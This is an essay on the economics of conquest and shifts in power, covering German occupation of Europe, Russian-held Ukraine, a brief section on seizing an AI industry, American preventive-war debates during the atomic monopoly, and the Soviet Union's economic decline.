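In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied five occupations of industrial societies and concluded that an invader can profit if it is ruthless enough to repress opposition and force people to collaborate. Until the 1990s, many scholars had assumed that nationalist resistance made conquering a modern country unprofitable. Liberman compared only what an occupier takes in with what it spends on keeping control, leaving out the costs of winning the territory and of any alliance that forms in response.

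Liberman thought that economic development helps the occupier. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, criticised Liberman's book but explained its reasoning. A rich country has more to take. Few of its people grow their own food, so an occupier that controls supplies can make them work or starve, and modern transport and communications make it easier to punish resistance. Germany used food in this way. In eastern Europe and the Balkans, it denied rations to people who did nothing useful for it, according to Hein Klemann (2020), in *Exploitation and destruction in Nazi-occupied Europe*. In the Czech lands, whose coal, steel and machinery it needed, it set official rations higher than anywhere else in occupied Europe.

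Local leaders often cooperated too. Most of the French political class thought collaboration a lesser evil, because the Germans would otherwise take what they wanted by force. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains that this kept Germany's extraction costs low. France's Vichy government handed over more money and manpower than the armistice required. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* traces this to 1941, when French leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a better place in a German-run Europe. Firms cooperated because the Germans paid them, though with money taken from the firms' own governments and central banks.

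### How much Germany took

Liberman estimated the value of what Germany took from France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and the Czech lands, subtracted the costs of occupation, and expressed the result as a share of each country's prewar national product. His figures run from each country's surrender to March 1944. Van Evera compares them with the shares that three of the warring powers mobilised at home:

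| Economy | Average share of prewar national product going to the war |
|---|---|
| Six conquered countries, net | 33% |
| – highest: Belgium and the Netherlands | 44% |
| – lowest: Denmark | 19% |
| Germany, 1940–43 | 52% |
| Britain, 1940–43 | 50% |
| United States, 1942–43 | 67% |

Relative to its prewar size, a conquered economy contributed about 63% as much to Germany's war effort as the German economy did. Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half a committed ally. The old governments could have mobilised more for their own defense than Germany extracted, so there was a transfer discount, but Germany still gained a great deal.

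Estimates of the share of Germany's war costs that other countries covered vary more. Klemann puts payments from occupied Europe at 93.6 billion marks. Adding unpaid booty and forced labour raises his figure to 118.2 billion, or 28.6% of Germany's war costs. Adam Tooze estimated the share at 25%. The German historian Götz Aly put it at 70%, but Klemann considers Aly's book closer to journalism than to scholarship.

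Klemann's 28.6% suggests a much lower yield than Liberman's figures. Occupied Europe's economy had been about twice the size of Germany's, so each unit of prewar output there contributed only about a fifth as much as a unit in Germany. The estimates differ partly because Klemann includes the poor, devastated east, which Liberman's average leaves out. The exchange rate probably also contributes to the difference. Germany fixed the franc so low that the mark was about 50% above its prewar value, and German accounts therefore recorded French goods at much less than they were worth.

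Older histories of the German war economy gave these supplies little attention. Scherner and White (2016), in *Paying for Hitler's War*, argue that Germany could not have fought a long war on several fronts without them. They estimate that foreign sources covered a quarter to a third of war costs and provided about the same share of munitions and materials. Historians had missed much of this because Germany spent most of the money inside the occupied countries, so its trade balance hardly changed. After the war, liberated countries also preferred not to discuss which of their companies had prospered. Scherner and White think Germany had more resources early in the war than most accounts assume, which makes its decisions to keep expanding look a little less reckless.

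### How France paid

Germany charged France 20 million marks (400 million francs) a day for the costs of occupation. This was far more than the occupation actually cost, and the French negotiators protested that such a sum would let the Germans buy the whole of France. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and German agencies used it to buy French goods, though at first they could not spend it as fast as it came in.

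Occhino and colleagues calculate that the French government raised 30% of the money for the occupation payments from taxes and 36% by borrowing, and created the remaining 34%, while controlling wages and prices to hold back inflation. The payments took about 37% of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5% in 1943. Over the whole occupation they came to 111% of a year's prewar output. By comparison, Germany's reparations between 1923 and 1931 came to 83% of a year's output, and Germany borrowed more from abroad than it paid. The French shares of output are probably somewhat too high, because the output figures omit much of the black market and the official price index understates inflation.

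The three economists conclude in the published version of their study that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). Klemann thinks Germany did badly in France, where it got 955 marks per head, compared with 1,667 in the Netherlands and 2,379 in Norway. The low franc may account for some of this, but Klemann attributes it mainly to French factories running short of coal and raw materials.

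### Why the yield fell

In 1941 western Europe reached full employment for the first time since 1929, largely because of German orders. By the end of that year coal and raw materials were running short. Germany needed them too, and Nazi leaders insisted on supplying Germans first, although French factories could have used the same coal to make goods for Germany. Officially recorded economic activity in France eventually fell by about half. In the Netherlands, where the data are best, it fell by about a quarter, or by 14% once Klemann allows for unrecorded production.

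German policy was also inconsistent. In 1940 Nazi planners wanted to turn France back into a largely agricultural country, and dropped the idea only after the advance into the Soviet Union stalled in the winter of 1941–42. Albert Speer, munitions minister from 1942, wanted French workers to produce in France, but his rivals in the Nazi Party wanted them in Germany. The German civilian workforce shrank from 39 million to 29 million between 1939 and 1944 as the army took men. From 1942 the Germans rounded up young men in western Europe for work in the Reich. According to Klemann, two went into hiding for each one taken, so the occupied country lost three workers for every one Germany gained.

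Germany brought in more than 7 million foreign workers over the course of the war, which helped keep its own factories running. But it could not keep increasing its share of a shrinking French economy. A conqueror that wants a resource to compound must leave enough behind to keep it productive, which is hard for a government fighting for survival.

### Poor returns in the east

Conquest yielded least in the east, where Hitler had wanted land since the 1920s. Germany received 1,170 marks per head from occupied western Europe and 90 from the occupied Soviet Union, Poland and the Baltic states. Poverty explains only a small part of the gap, since output per head before the war was about twice as high in the west, while payments per head were 13 times as high. The figures exclude plunder and forced labour, much of which came from the east. Even if all of it had come from there, the eastern total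 would have been only about 330 marks per head.

Combat mattered more. Western Europe saw little fighting for four years after June 1940, while in the Soviet Union the front moved back and forth across the same land and both armies lived off it. The Germans took what they needed and destroyed what they could not carry away. Plunder also drove people to join the partisans, whom Germany had to fight. War, genocide and hunger killed about 14% of the region's prewar population, compared with 1.3% in western Europe. Racial ideology made all this worse, because Germany meant to remove most of the inhabitants and so had little reason to keep their farms and factories working.

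Germany's conquests in the west helped pay for its invasion of the Soviet Union, since a considerable part of the French payments went to the war in the east rather than to the occupation of France. But the invasion ended the deliveries Germany had been buying from Stalin, and supplies from the conquered Soviet territory did not replace them.

Expansion also brought Germany stronger enemies, and by the end of 1941 it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. American leaders had opposed Hitler partly because they feared he could use Europe's industry, and Liberman's figures suggest they were right. The usefulness of the captured factories thus helped create the coalition that defeated Germany. Liberman deliberately leaves this effect out of his calculation, so his finding that conquest was profitable is compatible with it having led to Germany's defeat.

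### Other occupations

Liberman found that conquest yielded little in two of his cases: Germany's occupation of Belgium during the First World War, and the first phase of the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. In both, he argued, the occupiers gained little because they were not ruthless enough. Japan's empire, which included Korea from 1910, was profitable in his view. Japan had to develop industry in its colonies before drawing on it, so it needed to hold the colonies for a long time.

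Brooks doubts that ruthlessness explains so much. Liberman's sample includes only occupations in which the invader won and then tried to extract something, so it leaves out countries that fought too hard for this to happen. The weak resistance that let Germany defeat France in six weeks may also have made France easy to exploit. Britain might have been far less profitable if Germany had conquered it.

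The two also disagree about the Soviet Union's hold on eastern Europe after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war. By the 1980s, however, it was subsidising its allies, and in 1988 a report that put the subsidy at 17 billion dollars a year shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman counters that the allies' military spending, which he treats as a contribution to Soviet power, was larger than the subsidies. This depends on whether their armies would have fought for Moscow, and Brooks has good reason to doubt it, since Soviet troops had intervened in Hungary and Czechoslovakia to keep them in line. Soviet control of the region also helped provoke the creation of NATO, as Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* points out, much as Japan's push into southeast Asia had led to war with the United States.

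### Knowledge and scattered production

All the profitable cases come from an age of mines, farms and heavy industry. Brooks argues that the most advanced economies have since changed so much that conquering one would yield little even if nobody resisted. Skilled people can leave, and the machines they abandon may be of little use without them. New products need investors willing to take risks, but an occupier cannot credibly promise not to take their money. Supervision is also harder, because a foreman can see whether a miner is digging but not whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or shirking, and watching engineers more closely tends to make them less inventive.

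Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror might once have captured nearly everything needed to build a car. By the 1990s, it might have captured only the transmission factory, with the engine plant in one foreign country and the body plant in another. It could try to sell transmissions to the old customers, but they would look for a supplier outside the war zone. Companies had also begun to share research, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did on a new chip in 1992, so an invader might capture only part of a technology. An invader may also arrive too late to seize money. When Iraqi troops reached the banks of Kuwait City in 1990, the cash had already been transferred abroad electronically.

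Brooks adds that states have less need to conquer if their companies can buy what they want. American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations in 1989, and the United States gained that control without policing the population. This resembles Stresemann's answer to Germany's shortages and has the same weakness, since it works only while other governments allow the trade.

Liberman had already answered Van Evera's point that an occupier would have to withhold computers, arguing that computerised records, cameras and hidden microphones help the police more than they help dissidents. That is a good answer to the claim that computers make people ungovernable, and surveillance has improved enormously since he wrote. But it does not address Brooks's points about investment, invention and foreign suppliers. Brooks reasoned from how firms behave and could not test this well, because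 nobody had conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945.

### Russian-held Ukraine

Russia's seizure of parts of Ukraine, beginning in 2014, is a recent case. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) conclude that the territory is more likely to drain Russia than to enrich it. They stress the destruction from fighting and the number of people who resist or flee, both of which were large in most of the occupied area.

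The five occupied regions had 11.4 million people before 2014 and have at most 5 million now. Those who stayed tend to be older, less educated and in worse health. In 2024 the Russian-held part of the Donetsk region produced about $3 billion in output, less than a fifth of what a similar share of the region had produced under Ukraine. Russian-held Donetsk mined 2.9 million tons of coal in 2022, while the whole region had mined 37.8 million in 2013. In 2023 Moscow supplied 90% of the budgets of the four regions other than Crimea. Crimea, which Russia took almost without fighting, lost only 17% of its people and about 16% of its output, but it too depends on Russian subsidies. Reliable data are scarce, and Kosenko and Liberman regard their output estimates as upper limits.

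Russia has ruled harshly, with torture and kidnapping, so ruthlessness is evidently not enough to make conquest profitable. Germany took western Europe's factories mostly intact, with the workforce still living nearby, whereas Russia spent years shelling the places it wanted to take. Eastern Ukraine lived largely from coal, heavy industry and farming, the kinds of production Brooks thought easiest to exploit, so it is not a clear test of his theory. It does suggest that a mobile workforce can matter in these sectors too.

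### What a conqueror could take from an AI industry

The value of an AI industry lies mainly in its staff, its software and its compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). Of these, compute is most like a steelworks. An invader could capture data centres, unless the defenders wrecked them first, and could run their chips with far fewer workers than a coal mine needs. It would then have to replace the chips as better ones appeared. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and those factories depend on machines from the Netherlands, so no single conquest would capture the whole supply chain. Kosenko and Liberman mention Taiwan's semiconductor industry as a prize that might tempt China's leader, Xi Jinping. China could seize the factories, but it could not count on foreign firms to keep supplying parts, chemicals and repairs.

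A trained model is a set of files. Its owners could send a copy abroad and erase the original before an army arrived, much as Kuwait's bankers moved their deposits. An invader that got a copy could use it at nearly full value, but the victim could keep using its own copy, so the theft would not weaken the victim as the loss of a factory would. A spy or hacker could also steal the files without a war. A stolen model soon falls behind if its makers are still working elsewhere.

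The staff would be the hardest to hold. AI researchers are well paid and in demand, so many would probably leave before or during an invasion. Forcing the rest to invent things would run into the difficulties Brooks describes. But a leading AI company relies on far fewer people than a steel industry, and a conqueror might detain the most important ones. The Soviet Union moved many German scientists east after the Second World War. A conqueror would also depend less on researchers if AI systems did more of the research, because it could run captured models on captured chips if it had enough chips.

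For now, an invader could probably deny an AI industry to others more easily than use it. Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would give China no new computing power, but it would shift the balance in China's favor if American companies depended on them more than Chinese companies did.

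## The American atomic lead and the argument for preventive war, 1945–1954

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and its leaders knew the monopoly would end. They had built this lead at home, so keeping it did not require policing a conquered population. The lead also looked highly cumulative, because a state that could destroy cities unopposed might be able to dictate terms to others, including an order not to build bombs of their own. Some Americans and Britons wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, they expected their position to get worse. But the United States did not attack, and it won few concessions from Stalin through its monopoly.

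### The size of the lead

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Within two weeks of the first attack, Stalin had set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, sooner than most Americans had predicted. The Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that mid-1953 was the most likely date.

The American figures below come from declassified government records, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen:

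| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | – |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 17 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 11 |

From 1949 to 1954 the gap between the American and Soviet arsenals grew about ninefold, but the ratio of American to Soviet weapons fell from 170 to 11. The Soviet Union stayed four to five years behind throughout. Its arsenal in 1952 was as large as the American arsenal of 1948, and its arsenal in 1954 was slightly smaller than the American arsenal of 1949. The ratio fell even though the lag hardly changed, because the American growth rate had dropped. The American arsenal more than tripled in 1949 but grew by less than half in 1954.

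American officials worried less about these ratios than about how many Soviet bombs could reach American cities. In 1950 very few could. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions, and the other option was to smuggle bombs into American harbours on merchant ships.

### Calls to strike first

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote soon after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such programme early. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, urged Western governments to press for a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell and Churchill hoped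 that a threat would be enough, but it would work only if the Soviet Union believed it.

*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, connects proposals for preventive war with the memory of Hitler, whom many people thought the democracies should have fought earlier. Comparing Stalin to Hitler was popular, though the diplomat George Kennan reasoned that Stalin was much less of an adventurer. The conference paper *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) describes how the Munich agreement of 1938 came to stand for the rule that appeasing an aggressive dictator only postpones war.

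Air force officers had a professional reason to favor striking first. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), they planned to win a war by bombing rather than to deter one. There was no complete defense against bombers, so it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. In one general's words, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Gentile finds that the idea was widespread among air planners, who wrote about it guardedly because it offended American ideals.

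Two officials who spoke openly about preventive war in the summer of 1950 damaged their careers. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in August that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and Matthews later became ambassador to Ireland. A few days after the speech, Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to, and the air force suspended him.

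The historian Marc Trachtenberg made the fullest case that interest in preventive war extended beyond a few cranks. His 1988–89 article *A "Wasting Asset"* argued that the expected loss of nuclear superiority shaped American strategy from 1949 to 1954, and that many serious people discussed preventive war in private. In a 2012 roundtable on his work by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, two of the three reviewers thought he overstated the point. Such discussions are weak evidence of intent, because people who only considered a preventive war left behind papers similar to those of people who wanted one. Van Evera also uses the United States in 1950–54 as a case, along with Germany and Japan, to test his hypothesis that shifts in power cause war.

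### A promise nobody can enforce

If both sides know the odds of winning a war, it is not obvious why they would fight one. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, illustrates the puzzle with two states, A and B, dividing a territory. A has a 45% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. A would rather accept any share above 35% than fight, and B would rather let A have any share below 55%, so both would be better off with any border between those points than with war.

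The bargain can fail if the odds are about to change. Both sides would like the rising state to promise not to exploit its future strength, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant. The declining state may attack now because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

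Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the condition for war, building on a model that Fearon published in 1995. Two states divide something worth 1 in each of an endless series of rounds. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the war permanently destroys part of the value. The declining state is sure to prefer fighting in the first round if it cares enough about the future and

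Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning between the first round and the second, after which the odds stay the same, and *d* is the fraction of the value that war destroys. The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is the cost of war.

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the value, the rising state's chance of winning will increase from 30% to 70%, and both states value each round at 90% of the one before. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of permanently winning the remaining four-fifths, which is worth 5.6 rounds of full output.

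If the whole shift happens before the next round, Δ is 0.4, so the left side of the inequality is 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. The rising state can then demand 56% in every later round, which is what it could expect from a war. Even if the declining state keeps everything in the first round, waiting is worth only 4.96, so it fights.

If the same shift takes ten equal steps, Δ is 0.04 per round and the left side is only 0.032. Suppose the declining state concedes in each round what the rising state could expect from fighting in that round. The declining state's share then falls from 76% to 44%, and the whole series is worth about 5.7, slightly more than war. The declining state therefore keeps the peace, although it ends up in the same weak position. The more a state cares about the distant future, the slower the shift must be to avoid war, because the good years at the start count for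 less.

If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no decline, however sudden, could justify an attack in this model, because Δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

In the model, one war also settles the matter forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This was a practical question for American planners. Bombing Soviet laboratories would have delayed a Soviet bomb, but unless the United States also removed the Soviet government, it would have faced the same decision again a few years later, against a more hostile opponent.

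### Concessions that change the odds

In Powell's inequality, the shift in power comes from outside the bargaining, for instance because one economy grows faster. Fearon's 1996 model of territorial bargaining formalizes cumulativity by having the concessions themselves shift power. These concessions keep the peace unless a small one sharply changes the odds of winning a war.

In the original version, even a tiny jump can cause a war if both states are patient enough and one of them would rather fight than live with the existing division. Powell points out that this result depends on Fearon counting the costs of war only once, so that they hardly matter to a state that looks far ahead. If war instead destroys a lasting fraction *d* of the benefits, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain, which is the threshold in the preventive war inequality, rearranged. If war destroys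 a fifth of the value, a concession has to shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points. Powell thinks a river or mountain range would rarely shift them that much.

An atomic monopoly might matter a great deal, which helps explain why the two governments could not simply negotiate over the bomb. In principle, a rising state can avoid a preventive attack by limiting the source of its new strength. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and punish violators, with no country holding a veto. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Each side wanted the other to take the step that would most shift the balance of power, and there was no obvious way to break that step into smaller ones.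 Even after destroying their bombs, the Americans would still have known how to build more if the agreement collapsed.

Fearon shows that states give up sources of power more slowly than other things. Suppose the damage a war would do to the weaker state equals what the whole territory yields in one round, and states value each round at 90% of the one before. If the disputed territory has no effect on military strength, the stronger state can demand an extra 10% of it at once. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the stronger state can demand only an extra 1% per round, because the weaker state knows that every loss will lead to another. Stalin had a similar reason to resist any concession on the atomic programme, even if he might have made concessions on other issues.

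The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most power shifts large and fast enough to be dangerous come from decisions to arm. If a declining state can observe its rival's weapons programme, it can threaten to attack unless the programme stops. The United States was badly placed to make such a threat because it did not know where all the Soviet nuclear facilities were or how far the Soviet bomb programme had progressed.

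### From NSC 68 to Eisenhower

On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead and asked for a review of American strategy. The review produced NSC 68, which warned against any substantial further extension of Soviet control. The official Paul Nitze led the team that wrote it between February and April, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. Kennan and his fellow diplomat Charles Bohlen thought Nitze and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, exaggerated the Soviet danger.

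Nitze's team estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and thought that 100 bombs delivered on American targets would do serious damage. The later estimate for 1954 is 150, fairly close to theirs. The team considered preventive war and rejected it. They thought an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

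NSC 68 recommended a large military build-up instead of preventive war, partly to support "calculated and gradual coercion" to roll back Soviet power. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which the defense budget roughly tripled. Trachtenberg argues that American leaders were cautious in the first year of the Korean War because they thought their forces would be weak until the build-up took effect, and that they became bolder as it did. By 1953 they again expected their advantage to disappear, this time because of Soviet hydrogen bombs.

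President Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

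Eisenhower's worry fits a route to war that Powell describes as separate from the commitment problem. In this case, a state fights because it expects to lose more by deterring its rival forever than by trying to eliminate the threat. The simple models leave out the cost of maintaining peace, but by 1953 the United States was spending more than a tenth of its national output on its armed forces.

Eisenhower made deterrence cheaper by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. In autumn 1953 his administration gave up on rolling back Soviet power, though he preferred not to rule out using force first. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became serious. The army chief, Matthew Ridgway, objected strongly, and at the end of the year the administration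 rejected preventive war in a new statement of national policy.

### Why the United States did not attack

In the first years of its atomic monopoly, the United States lacked the means to fight a preventive war. It had 13 bombs in 1947, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Strategic Air Command, set up in 1946 to deliver the weapons, lacked trained crews and reliable maps of Soviet targets.

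A larger attack might not have worked either. In May 1949 a committee led by the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not bring about surrender or seriously hinder the Red Army's advance into western Europe.

That advance was the Soviet Union's way to counter the bomb. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and nobody expected them to hold the continent. A war begun to protect the American lead would have started with the loss of the industrial region the United States most wanted to keep out of Soviet hands. Germany had drawn heavily on that region's factories a few years earlier, and the Soviet Union might have done the same. The Americans might also have had to bomb western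 Europe to liberate it.

By the early 1950s the United States had enough bombs to do far more damage than before, but the Soviet Union had some too, and its bombers could reach London and Paris. For most of the time that the Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic weapons, the United States could not have won quickly. The best opportunity, if there was one, came between about 1950 and 1953, when the American arsenal was growing fast and the Soviet Union could deliver few bombs across the ocean, but much of the American air force was busy in Korea.

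*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that the most important reason for American restraint was a strong moral aversion to starting wars. Truman told Americans in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The objection was to starting a war rather than to bombing cities, which the United States had done on a large scale in 1945. Military obstacles were enough to explain restraint before 1949. Moral aversion probably mattered more afterwards, when an attack had become more feasible, and the treatment of Matthews and Anderson suggests that the government took the objection seriously. But the aversion was not absolute, since Eisenhower could still imagine a duty to attack.

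After a victory, the United States would have had to disarm and govern a devastated Soviet Union spanning eleven time zones, or leave and risk the rise of another hostile government. In 1954 Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with such a victory when everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok lay in ruins, without a government or communications. The territory would have been negative-cumulative, because for many years policing it would have used more resources than it could yield.

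### Why the monopoly brought so few concessions

Truman expected the bomb to give the United States a great geopolitical advantage, but according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react. Stalin took the attack on Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union that upset the postwar balance of power. In security dilemma terms, the bomb made the United States feel safer but gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own as fast as possible.

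Stalin also had good reason to appear unimpressed, since any sign of fear would have invited more pressure. At the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether the American secretary of state had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. A year later Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. This was a reasonable judgement, given how few bombs there were.

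A state also cannot credibly threaten war over a small enough loss, as Fearon notes. Soviet control of eastern Europe grew in steps such as rigged elections, arrests and forced mergers of political parties, and no single step seemed worth an atomic war. The Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, in the third year of the American atomic monopoly. Slantchev adds that even a state certain to lose a war keeps some bargaining power, because its opponent would rather concede something than suffer the losses needed to win. The Soviet Union was far from certain to lose, and its troops already occupied the countries in dispute.

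The bomb may have been more useful for protection. In the summer of 1948, after Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Bombers of this type had attacked Hiroshima, but none of those sent to Britain had been modified to carry atomic weapons. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Some American officials concluded that a quiet show of atomic strength had worked. But it is hard to tell how much the bombers contributed, because the airlift had succeeded, a Western counter-blockade was hurting eastern Germany, and Stalin had avoided war from the start.

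## The Soviet Union falls behind while its nuclear deterrent holds, 1970–1991

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, and no enemy could invade it without risking annihilation. Its economy was also as close in size to the American one as it would ever be. By 1991 it had lost its allies and then broken apart, although nobody had attacked it. Its rivals had pulled ahead mainly through domestic growth, so the Soviet collapse helps show how such a lead can affect a country that is safe from conquest.

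### A slowing economy

Apart from the war years, the Soviet economy grew fast from the 1920s to the 1960s. Growth then slowed, halving between 1975 and 1980, according to Brooks and Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked at 57% of American output in 1970, but the agency's own economists thought this too high. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one.

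A difference of one point a year would bring 57% down to 52% only slowly, over a decade. But output figures understated the problem, because Soviet factories made many goods that wore out quickly or that nobody could use. The gap was far wider in new technology. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many. Foreign patents granted to Soviet scientists fell by almost 11% between 1981 and 1985, while the country spent a growing share of its national income on research.

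Defence took 15–20% of Soviet output in the early 1980s, several times the American share. Supporting allies and clients was a further expense. Brooks cites a RAND study that put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3% of national output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of it going to eastern Europe. The Soviet Union sent its allies oil and raw materials that were becoming more expensive to extract, and received goods that were mostly worse than those it could have bought on the world market.

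Military spending also made the technological lag harder to fix. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research. This left civilian industry short of resources, and slow civilian growth then left less money for the next generation of weapons. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had matched American hydrogen bombs and missiles by concentrating its resources on them while its economy was growing fast. By the early 1980s senior officers wanted a similar crash programme in microelectronics, but the economy could no longer easily pay for one.

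### Ogarkov's warning

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best known of these officers. He warned publicly that electronics was making conventional weapons almost as destructive as nuclear ones. According to a later report by the American journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov said in a 1983 conversation that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. He added that American children were playing with computers while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office.

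Ogarkov hinted that the Soviet government could not let computers spread freely. To keep control of its own citizens, it had to withhold the tools of a knowledge-based economy, which is much the same problem Van Evera saw for occupiers. Soviet offices kept photocopiers locked up because people could use them to copy banned writing, and a personal computer with a printer would have been harder to control. Military secrecy also kept knowledge from spreading. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, recalled that most Soviet electronics went to the defence sector, which was completely closed to outsiders. American engineers could read one another's papers, change employers and start companies, so an advance in one place soon helped people elsewhere.

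Secrecy's contribution to the slowdown is hard to estimate because central planning also gave factory managers little reason to try anything new. Both problems did more harm as industry came to depend on fast-changing technology.

### Outside the world's supply chains

Western companies were meanwhile making one another more productive. New chips and aircraft had become so expensive to develop that firms began to share the cost. By one count, firms in information technology and biotechnology formed an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. More than 90% of the alliances formed in the 1980s were, by many estimates, among firms in North America, western Europe and Japan. Companies also moved production to wherever it was cheapest or best, and the value of American offshore outsourcing rose from $49 billion in 1972 to $356 billion in 1987.

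The Soviet Union and its allies had to make almost all their components themselves. Brooks and Wohlforth stress that Western firms cooperated most in computers, telecommunications, aerospace and other industries that also supply modern armies. Being shut out of this cooperation therefore weakened the Soviet Union militarily too.

Western governments reinforced this isolation through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. Its members agreed to restrict sales of listed goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, to communist countries. Some restricted goods still got through, as in the early 1980s, when a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied equipment that the Soviet Union could use to make quieter submarine propellers.

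Soviet spies also stole a lot of technology, but Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, later described their frustration at the economy's inability to use it. This suggests CoCom was not the main obstacle. A stolen design soon becomes obsolete, and the thief has no access to the people working on the next one. The Soviet Union had also isolated itself by banning foreign direct investment from the 1920s until 1987.

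CoCom's export controls probably mattered more once Soviet leaders wanted to open the economy, because Western governments were unlikely to relax them while Soviet foreign policy remained threatening. In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Ogarkov's successor, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union was in trouble and could not remain isolated.

The Western lead was growing, but only partly because existing advantages produced new ones. Soviet growth had been falling since 1960, long before companies began forming so many alliances, so the decline had domestic origins. The alliances made it harder to reverse, because a country outside them had to pay for all its own research while its rivals shared the cost of theirs.

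### From acceleration to retreat

Soviet leaders had begun to feel the strain before Gorbachev took power. When the independent trade union Solidarity challenged Poland's Communist government in 1980–81, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, decided against sending troops. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said the country had used up its quota of interventions.

Gorbachev at first planned higher military spending for 1986–90, escalated the war in Afghanistan and sent more arms to client states, apparently expecting faster growth to pay for it. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that the country was already at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. The faster growth never came. The budget deficit rose from 2.4% of output in 1986 to 11% in 1989, and the government's internal debt rose from 20% to 43%.

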